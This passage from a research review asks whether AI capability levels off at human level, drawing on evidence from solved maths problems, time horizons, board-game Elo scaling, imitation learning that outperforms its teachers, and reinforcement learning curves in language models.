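If AI had levelled off at the level of the best mathematicians, the count should have stayed near its old rate, or risen only as much as extra copies and speed allowed. A jump to 16 times the record, including problems this old, is hard to reconcile with such a plateau. Among these measures, this is the strongest evidence against a plateau at human level, though it covers only mathematics.

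The count will be less useful for detecting a later slowdown. At most 68 of the 100 problems remain unsolved, and they are likely to be harder than the ones solved first, so the number solved per month should eventually drop even if models keep improving. New problems may not make up for this. Tao (2026) worries that AI is using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but solving most of these teaches mathematicians nothing.

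A plain count also gives a minor result the same weight as a major one. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of open problems that Epoch sorts into tiers of significance with the help of mathematicians. If the set and the tiers stay fixed, researchers can see whether models are solving problems in higher tiers over time, though models could solve every problem in this set too.

Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for the results OpenAI released in October, but he expects that some would follow if mathematicians understood the ideas well enough to build on them. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who measures capability by immediate usefulness. Finding uses for a solution is a separate and slower task than solving the problem, and a count of solved problems doesn't measure it.

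### Where answers are hard to check

These measures are limited to tasks whose results can be verified by running the code, waiting for the event or checking the proof. Reinforcement learning also depends on verification, because training can reward a successful attempt only if it can identify one. Models might therefore keep improving in mathematics and programming while levelling off near human performance at choosing a research question or judging an argument. In its study of the acceleration since 2024, Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

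There is good evidence that models are weaker on such tasks. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial in which six models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

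In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from the capabilities index with data that OpenAI and Google published on work inside the companies. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as those Google observed. The gap widened between June and October 2026.

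Part of the gap could come from the extrapolation. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with ability, so small errors on the index become large errors in hours. In their fit, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of ability, or four to five points on Epoch's index. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so explaining the whole gap this way would take an error of more than 20 points. A more likely explanation is that ordinary work differs from METR's tasks. Instructions are vaguer, much of the relevant knowledge is in colleagues' heads, and nobody has written a test for whether the job is done.

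This evidence makes it unsafe to infer general ability from the index or from time horizons, but it does not yet show a plateau at human level. A model that produces no useful evaluation designs is worse at this work than METR's staff, so it cannot have levelled off at their standard. It might have levelled off lower down, but a single set of results cannot show a trend. Naam's comparison covers two dates, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew between them, though much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

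Forecasting is an intermediate case. The answers arrive, but often months later, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was sensible. A forecaster must also weigh conflicting reports about events that have no close precedent. Models improved steadily at forecasting and appear to have caught up with very good human forecasters, so a need for judgment does not by itself stop progress short of human level. It helps that developers can train and test models on thousands of past questions with known answers. They have no comparable archive of research proposals with a record of how each would have turned out.

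Without such a record, developers have to rely on people's opinions to train and measure models. This could cause a real plateau near human level, because a model trained on its judges' approval isn't rewarded for being right when they are wrong. It could also make models appear to level off while they are still improving. For example, if a model designed a good evaluation but METR's staff failed to see its value, they would give it the same low mark as a bad one.

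## Board games, where skill can be measured above the best humans

The rules of a board game decide who wins, so researchers can rank two programs by having them play each other, without anyone having to recognise good moves, even when both programs would beat any person. The usual measure is the Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their average score against each other, with a win counting as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A player is expected to score 50% against an opponent with the same rating, 76% against one rated 200 points lower, and 91% against one rated 400 points lower.

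In symbols, a player with rating $r_i$ expects to score

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

against a player with rating $r_j$. The ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. As Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, points out, they are useless for rock paper scissors, where this fails.

In chess, human ratings run from about 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest, according to *Chessformer* (2026). In July 2021, the program Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3547, while the human record was still Magnus Carlsen's 2882 from 2014. At his peak, Carlsen would have been expected to score about 2% of the possible points against Stockfish 13.

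Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that a program's score against a champion cannot exceed 100%, like a benchmark score, but its rating can keep rising.

The ratings of chess programs show no plateau at human level. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected results for programs from 1957 to 2019 and found a gain of 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. One straight line fits novice, grandmaster and superhuman programs, and computing power explains 88% of the variation in ratings. Ratings after 2006 come only from programs playing each other, so the upper part of the line is a less direct comparison with humans. The line is evidence that chess has no special barrier at human level, but it provides little evidence about learning because engineers wrote most of these programs'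 chess knowledge by hand.

### Copying people and practising alone in Go

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations. Early versions first learned from thousands of games between people, then improved by playing against themselves (DeepMind, 2017). In March 2016 one version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

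The following year, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and used no human games. Its network looks at a position and gives a probability $p_a$ to each move $a$, along with an estimate $v$ of who will win. A search then simulates 1,600 continuations and produces better probabilities, $\pi_a$. After the game, training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

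$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the game's result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The middle term is a cross-entropy, like a language model's loss, and the last term discourages large parameters. As the network improves, it makes the search stronger, so the moves it learns to predict also get better.

Silver and colleagues tested the effect of human data by training a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves of people on KGS, an online Go server. The human-trained network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version of AlphaGo Lee that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. The researchers report that learning progressed smoothly throughout,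 so the curve did not suddenly flatten as AlphaGo Zero passed human level.

The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, even though it was the weaker player. It correctly guessed 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero. But AlphaGo Zero's estimates of who would win those games were more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn this capturing pattern early. It also came to prefer some corner sequences that professionals had not known.

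A larger AlphaGo Zero network trained for 40 days. The table gives its rating and those of the earlier versions.

| Player | What it learned from | Search during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's network alone | Human games first | No | about 2,200 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | Self-play only | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games, then self-play | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games, then self-play | Yes | 3,739 |
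| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Human games, then self-play | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Self-play only | Yes | 5,185 |

A 4–1 result corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, which puts Lee Sedol at roughly 3,500 on this scale and AlphaGo Zero some 1,700 points above him. Five games are too few for a precise figure, and ratings from self-play tend to be inflated, so the researchers included the matches against people. But AlphaGo Zero was almost certainly far above human level, since AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online and AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11.

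The first figure in the table comes from *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), which describes QZero, a newer program that learned Go from self-play in about five months without search in training. AlphaGo Zero's network also had a better design, so the 855-point gap between the two networks playing alone does not measure the value of self-play. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new designs on identical data and added search, the new one was about 1,200 points stronger. The KGS comparison is better evidence of the value of self-play because both networks had the same design.

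Master had much the same design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but began by learning from human games. It still surpassed human level. It finished 327 Elo points below AlphaGo Zero, but the human games may not be the reason, because Master also used hand-written features of the board.

Two studies extend the comparison to other games. *From Imitation to Interaction* (2026) trained programs for Schnapsen, a two-player card game. A program that imitated recorded games did worse the further ahead its opponent searched, while one trained by reinforcement learning won most of its 16 match-ups with strong opponents. Its advantage was less consistent against opponents that coped better with the hidden cards. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an agent rated above all 14,613 other players of an online strategy game. The certainty of this lead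 depends on how much each game changes a player's rating. With small adjustments, the 95% interval for the lead is 49 to 228 points, but with adjustments twice as large it is −33 to 216, which includes zero. Ratings may be too noisy to confirm a small lead over the best people, and a lead as large as AlphaGo Zero's is far easier to establish.

### Perfect play as an asymptote

In a small game, a computer can work out the best move in every position. A perfect player cannot improve, so researchers can find the asymptote of a scaling curve by measuring that player's rating. For text, they have to estimate the lowest possible loss by extrapolation.

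Jones used this to study Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own two sides. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and Jones set its rating to zero. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learns other games in the same way. He saved 2,800 copies during training and had them play about 700 million games.

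On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute stayed near random play at first, then rose steadily by about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, and flattened at perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so the 9×9 board needed over 100,000 times as much as the 3×3 board. Ratings rose smoothly, without the jumps that Jones had thought might come when a network found some key insight.

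Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of network size in two more games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop pieces into a grid to make a line of four. In Pentago, they try to make a line of five on a board whose quarters rotate. The researchers trained each size of network six times and rated over 2,000 agents. The Connect Four trend held until the agents were within ten points of a perfect solver. Pentago ratings flattened near a benchmark player that used a four-terabyte database of perfect moves for the first half of the game.

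They also showed that a straight line in Elo is a power law in disguise. If a player's strength is $\gamma = 10^{r/400}$, the expected score is $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$. A gain of 400$\alpha$ points per tenfold compute then means that strength grows as the $\alpha$ power of compute $C$:

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1+(C_j/C_i)^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this describes a lottery in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute draws two-thirds of the numbers, so it wins two-thirds of the time. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares AI agents against this same slope, exactly 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, because a system gains this much by making more independent attempts and keeping the best.

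| Game | Elo points per tenfold training compute | Expected score with twice the opponent's compute | Where the line ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 500 | 70% | Perfect play |
| Connect Four | 220 | 59% | Perfect play |
| Pentago | 220 | 59% | Close to perfect play |
| Oware | about 150 | 56% | Large networks trained badly |
| Lottery | 400 | 67% | No end |

Neither study tested human players. But the lines run straight from weak play to perfect or nearly perfect play, so if human players fall anywhere between, the lines did not bend at their level. This is evidence against the idea that tasks become much harder to learn at human level. It cannot rule out a plateau that comes from imitating humans, because these agents never saw a human game.

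A curve can also flatten for a mundane reason, as it did in Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits. The largest networks played worse than smaller ones, although a larger network can represent any strategy that a smaller one can. Neumann and Gros suspected that the cause was how the program presented the board to the network. A follow-up, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), links such reversals to games in which end-of-game positions appear unusually often in training.

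AlphaGo Zero's curve ends in a long, nearly flat stretch far above human level. Neumann and Gros suggest that its network was too small for the compute used to train it, perhaps by a factor of up to 100. They extrapolate from much simpler games and a different kind of network, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Loss was a poor guide to strength in these games. When the researchers tested Connect Four agents on positions labelled by a perfect solver, the error in predicting the winner hardly changed with network size and rose again for the largest networks, even though those networks had much higher ratings. This may be partly because the positions came from random games, and strong players seldom reach such positions. Someone who saw only the loss curve would have concluded that making the networks larger had stopped helping.

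### When a learner outplays its teachers

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so it avoided any limit that imitating them might impose. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether imitation does impose such a limit by training chess models only on games between weak players. The researchers trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, on games from Lichess, a free chess site, with player ratings capped at 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They were not given a board or the rules, and received no reward for winning.

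The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among its predictions. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it predicts for a human player. Near 0, it always plays the move with the highest predicted probability. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players.

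At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator cannot beat its best teacher. Suppose $k$ teachers are equally likely to have supplied any move, and $R(f_i)$ is the average quality of teacher $i$'s moves. The imitator $\bar f$ plays a mixture of their moves, so

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A model trained on people's moves can play better than those people when its sampling temperature is low, because it then plays the move they would choose most often. The argument that learners converge on the ability of the people who wrote their data is right that an average cannot exceed its highest value, but it assumes that the model reproduces the full distribution of their moves.

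Suppose 100 players face the same position and 40 find the best move. The other 60 either make many different mistakes or mostly make the same one.

| Position | Best move | Most popular mistake | Other mistakes | Best move found at temperature 1 | Best move found near temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered mistakes | 40 players | 10 players | 50 players | 40% | 100% |
| Shared trap | 40 players | 45 players | 15 players | 40% | 0% |

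If three-quarters of difficult positions are of the first kind, a model that copies the players' distribution finds the best move 40% of the time, no more often than a typical player. A model that always takes the most popular move finds it 75% of the time. A larger network or more games by the same players would not raise that figure, because they would only give a more accurate estimate of how often players choose each move, and the trap would still be the most popular move in the other quarter of positions.

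Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature helped mostly in a few positions. It raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions. This makes sense if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, with different players making different blunders.

They attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. In common positions, the moves of players rated up to 1500 varied less than those of players rated up to 1000. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors, because the mistakes stronger players still make are more often ones they share.

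The models' limit could come from the network, which has to work out the position from a written list of moves, rather than from their teachers. The three models gained about 500, 200 and 0 points over their best teachers, but all ended near 1500. If the teachers had set the limit, the models trained on weaker players should have levelled off lower. Training a fourth model of the same size on much stronger players' games would help to distinguish the two explanations.

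Evidence from larger chess models suggests that a model's strength depends on both its teacher and the kind of training data. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a 210-million-parameter model on a billion games between players rated at least 1800. It reached 1837 on a scale based on Stockfish, which is not directly comparable with Lichess ratings. Further training on games by players rated at least 2200 raised this only to 1890. Badanin also reports that an earlier network of similar size, trained on Stockfish's evaluations of moves, reached 2895 without search in fast games on Lichess. Evaluations are more informative than records of chosen moves because they also show how bad the alternatives were. The network was still far weaker than Stockfish with search, so a learner can finish below its teacher as well as above it.

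### Combining what different teachers know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the voting effect in the chess models "skill denoising" and describe two other ways a model can outperform its teachers. They tested all three with simulated experts that wrote sentences about fictional people and places, so the language models could not have learned the facts elsewhere.

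In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at a low temperature. The experts' wrong answers were scattered, so the right answer was usually the most common one even though only about 20 experts gave it.

Voting fails when most people share a misconception, but a model can still do well if the people who know a subject write most of the text about it. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill selection". Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 30% of the time, and a doctor is the reverse. Each averages 60%. If each writes nine-tenths of the text on their own subject, a model that copies this text exactly is right $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 84\%$ of the time in both subjects. It beats both people overall without sampling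 at a low temperature, though the specialist in each subject is still more accurate there. The earlier proof does not apply because the two people are no longer equally likely to have written each sentence. In the experiments, models trained on text from enough experts came close to perfect accuracy, even though each expert knew only a small part of the facts.

The third effect, "skill generalization", concerns questions that no teacher could answer. One expert might know who directed a film and another where that director was born, so neither can say where the film's director was born. A model trained on both experts' facts, along with 80,000 examples of similar two-step questions, answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing from simple patterns in the data. Rewording the training facts in several ways raised the score to 37%, and letting the model write out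 the intermediate step raised it to over 60%.

These effects can make an imitator better than any of its individual teachers, but the demonstrated gains come from removing errors and combining existing knowledge. None of them is comparable to AlphaGo Zero's 1,700-point lead over Lee Sedol. Zhang and colleagues state that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, and Abreu and colleagues leave the discovery of new skills outside their framework.

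### How far the lesson carries beyond games

People had studied Go for thousands of years, and their best play was still far from the limit. Long experience and intense competition are therefore poor evidence that human experts are close to the best possible performance. The room for improvement differs from task to task, so we cannot infer from Go how much remains in medicine or law.

AlphaGo Zero also had unusually good conditions for learning. Its developers gave it the exact rules, which it used to simulate the result of any sequence of moves and to score every finished game. It could play millions of games in three days, and losing did no harm. A system that designs clinical trials has no such simulator and might wait years to learn whether a design was good. Computer programming and formal proof are closer to games, because a computer can often check the results quickly.

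Researchers can apply a rating scale to other tasks, but this does not give those tasks the feedback that a game provides. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) rates agents on single-player tasks by treating the higher of two scores as a win, then fits a straight line between Elo and the logarithm of compute. *When Agents Slow Down* applies Elo to open-ended tasks, where raw scores do not have a stable meaning. But if people decide which of two results is better, their judgement can limit what the scale can measure, as an answer key does.

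The benefits of voting also extend to only some tasks outside board games. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about short Wikipedia passages. Each of these questions has one right answer that many readers would find. A vote can't pick out the correct answer to an unsolved research problem, because that answer isn't popular, and choosing the most common phrase rarely produces the best line in a poem.

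AlphaGo Master is the game program most similar to current language models, which also learn first by imitating people and then by reinforcement. In the second stage, where the rules of Go determined who had won each game, Master became far stronger than the people it had imitated.

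## Reinforcement learning curves in language models

Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 go through a second stage of training much like AlphaGo Master's, which brought gains that pretraining loss did not reflect. When a program can check the answers, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes several attempts at a problem, often 16, and the program marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

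### A curve with a built-in ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to this kind of training:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after an amount of compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the asymptote, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which half the gain is reached, and $B$ sets the steepness of the curve. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour), mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems. Every 100 training steps, the team gave the model 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems held out of training and measured the share of correct answers.

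Fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, the curve gave an asymptote of 0.645, and the model's performance stayed close to the prediction up to 100,000 GPU-hours. A power law fitted to the same measurements gave an asymptote of 1.0, or 0.74 when the earliest measurements were excluded. The estimated limit therefore depends on the formula, as it does for the irreducible loss.

Near the asymptote, the remaining gap shrinks as $C^{-B}$. With the standard recipe's $B$ of 1.92, ten times the compute closes about 99% of the gap, whereas in pretraining it removes only about a third of the reducible loss. A reinforcement learning run can therefore nearly reach its recipe's asymptote with a practical amount of compute, so flat curves are common.

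Several changes moved the asymptote:

| Change | Asymptote before | Asymptote after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Longer outputs, from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Larger training batches | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| A larger base model, Llama 4 Scout | 0.610 | 0.710 |

Repeated runs suggest an error margin of about 0.02. The choice of loss function also moved the asymptote. Other choices, such as how to average the loss over tokens or rescale the rewards, mainly changed how fast the model approached it. The paper is inconsistent about one choice, how to coordinate the copy of the model that writes the attempts with the copy in training. The two copies can either work in alternating phases or both run continuously, with the writing copy receiving each update as soon as it is ready. The abstract lists this choice among those that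 affect only speed, but according to an appendix it also moves the asymptote.

These effects depend on the rest of the training recipe. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then undid them one at a time, the asymptote of the 8-billion-parameter model hardly changed, even when they removed the more precise arithmetic.

A run with a higher asymptote can also score lower at first. Suppose both output lengths start from a pass rate of 0.30 (an invented figure). On the fitted curves, the run with shorter outputs leads by 0.60 to 0.53 after 16,000 GPU-hours, and the run with longer outputs overtakes it at about 35,000. Someone who stopped at 16,000 would see that the shorter-output run was almost flat and might conclude that the model had reached its limit.

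### What the asymptote measures

The asymptote is a pass rate for one model, trained with one recipe, on one mixture of 1,000 problems. If a model always solves 600 of the problems and never solves the other 400, its asymptote is 0.60. Removing 200 of the unsolved problems would raise the asymptote to 0.75 without changing the model. The formula has no term for human performance, and the team did not measure how well people solve the problems.

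The formula always yields an asymptote because a pass rate cannot exceed 1, so finding one is not evidence of a barrier. The asymptotes also changed for reasons unrelated to human ability. More precise arithmetic raised one by nine percentage points, which should not happen if it reflected a barrier at human level.

The base model learned from human text, so human ability could still limit the result indirectly if reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond what its base model could already do.

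### Does training only sharpen the base model?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current methods cannot. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems on which a model succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts. If $p_i$ is the chance of solving problem $i$ in one attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over } i \text{ of } \big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

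Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large $k$, the measure shows how many problems are within the model's reach at all.

They found that trained models did better at small $k$, but that their base models overtook them, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at $k=128$. The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter model performed over the course of training on test problems from a collection of competition mathematics.

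| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

An invented example shows how the curves can cross. A base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt. After training, it has an 80% chance on 70 of them and no chance on the other 30, so pass@1 rises from 2% to 56%. But the base model overtakes the trained one at about 60 attempts per problem. By 256 attempts, the base model has solved about 99% of the problems, while the trained model remains at 70%.

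Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, since many maths answers are short numbers. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's solutions to the hardest school maths problems it had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23. The curves also crossed in coding, where guessing is nearly impossible. On a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved.

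The researchers also tested an existing model trained on a stronger model's solutions. Its pass@k was well above its base model's at every $k$, so the measure can detect a wider range of abilities when there is one. They say the results differ from those in Go because there are so many possible texts that a model must start from its pretrained habits to earn any reward, and attempts that stray far from those habits are mostly nonsense.

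More recent work supports part of this. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model favours but does not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses at large $k$ to problems that the base model rarely solves, where training can make the model settle on a wrong approach before it has produced a correct attempt.

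### Longer and broader training

The model in the table trained for only 450 steps. In 2025, ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps and, according to Khatri and colleagues, found solution strategies beyond the base model's. Progress under that method levelled off at around 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (2025) got past this plateau by taking 512 attempts at each problem instead of 16, which improved results more than training for longer.

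More attempts help because the model can learn only from problems it sometimes solves. If it has a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will succeed at least once in 16 attempts 8% of the time, and at least once in 512 attempts 92% of the time. The plateau at 3,000 steps therefore came at least partly from the model making too few attempts at each problem.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model became able to solve some of them, but it also lost the ability to solve a growing number of others. Part of the gain could be luck, since a model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time and might succeed on a second test without any training. A run that learned only from problems with no successes in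 eight attempts provides better evidence, because its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

Whether pass@1024 rises or falls also depends on the task. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 maths problems. Pass@1024 fell on most of the maths tests, as Yue's team would predict. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

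Cheng and colleagues also found that the trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, an average of 2.66 instead of 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may not have been new, because 16 answers are a small sample. The team also proved mathematically that changing how often a model picks its existing strategies is enough to raise or lower pass@k at large $k$. Whether the two models' pass@k curves cross therefore doesn't show whether the trained model has learned anything new.

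### When sharpening amounts to a new ability

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so any base model would eventually write any proof if it had unlimited attempts. A problem should therefore count as "within the base model's reach" only if the model can solve it in some practical number of attempts. On long problems, a model can go beyond that reach just by becoming more reliable.

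*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can enable a model to solve problems that were out of reach in practice, just by sharpening its existing skills. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It completes the solution about once in a million attempts, so its chance of succeeding within 256 attempts is 0.02%. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 90%, the model succeeds in 12% of attempts.

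The base model's limit need not be at human level. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that no person had managed to prove. If reinforcement learning only raises the probability of outputs that the base model could already produce, the base models behind those systems already assigned some probability to the necessary steps.

### A bound that moves with pretraining

If base models do limit reinforcement learning, better pretraining should raise the limit. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues tested this with chess, where they could control both stages. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with one correct solution.

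Models with lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 at the lowest level of reinforcement learning compute and 0.99 at the highest. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. For the 20-million-parameter models, the only ones with runs long enough to fit the S-curve, pretraining loss also predicted the asymptote. The pattern was similar in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, based on 14 copies saved between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens.

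Shen and colleagues also examined how reinforcement learning affected individual moves. On easy puzzles, it mostly made correct moves the model already preferred more likely. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. Pass@16 barely changed in the larger models during reinforcement learning, while more pretraining raised it. In this setting, pretraining did more to widen the range of puzzles a model could solve, and reinforcement learning made it solve them more reliably.

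A plateau after reinforcement learning therefore applies only to one base model and one training recipe. Even with both fixed, there may be plenty of room for improvement, since the model that Yue's team followed reached a pass@1 of 28%, while its base model had a pass@256 of 69%.

### Larger models and longer tasks

Commercial developers report sustained improvement with no visible ceiling. In Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), pass@1 and pass@16 on training problems both rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, and accuracy on unseen problems also rises. Meta takes this as a sign that the model is becoming more reliable without losing diversity. But 16 attempts are probably too few to tell whether diversity is preserved, because the crossings that Yue's team found usually occurred at more than 16.

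Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes similar straight-line gains, including in agentic coding, over thousands of steps for a model with about a trillion parameters. Microsoft AI changed the recipe during the run, raising the limit on output length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and switching to newer base models. To carry progress over, it trained each new base model on about a million successful solutions from the earlier run, then resumed reinforcement learning. The results show that developers can keep scores rising by making such changes, but not that scores would have kept rising under a fixed recipe.

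A trend that looks straight can be the middle of an S-curve. Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and both shapes matched the data almost equally well. By step 350, the model trained only on maths had stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and code had begun to level off.

For long tasks, the available evidence comes from smaller models. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to plan trips using search tools. Larger models succeeded more often under every reward scheme tested, and the paper names the capacity of the base model as a main bottleneck.

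### What would show a true ceiling

A flat curve from one recipe is weak evidence of a general limit, so a stronger test would vary the factors that might be causing the plateau. Researchers could train a series of base models with lower and lower pretraining loss, each until its curve flattened, using long outputs and many attempts per problem. If the asymptotes stopped rising while pretraining loss kept falling, the limit would probably lie in something other than the base model or the recipe. That conclusion would also require pass@k at large $k$ to stop rising, because otherwise the models would still be gaining abilities that training had failed to make reliable.

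The tasks would need to have correct answers and be hard enough that even the best models could still improve. A rating scale without a maximum would help. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* found that the ratings of game-playing agents rose by 224 to 241 points per tenfold increase in compute, and that ratings could be extrapolated but average rewards could not.

To show that such a ceiling is linked to human ability, the asymptotes would also have to fall near the scores of a single human group across tasks on which that group's performance varies. The rewards would have to come from automatic checkers rather than human judges. No published study has met all these conditions. The closest is the chess study, in which the asymptote kept rising as pretraining loss fell, but only for models with 20 million parameters.
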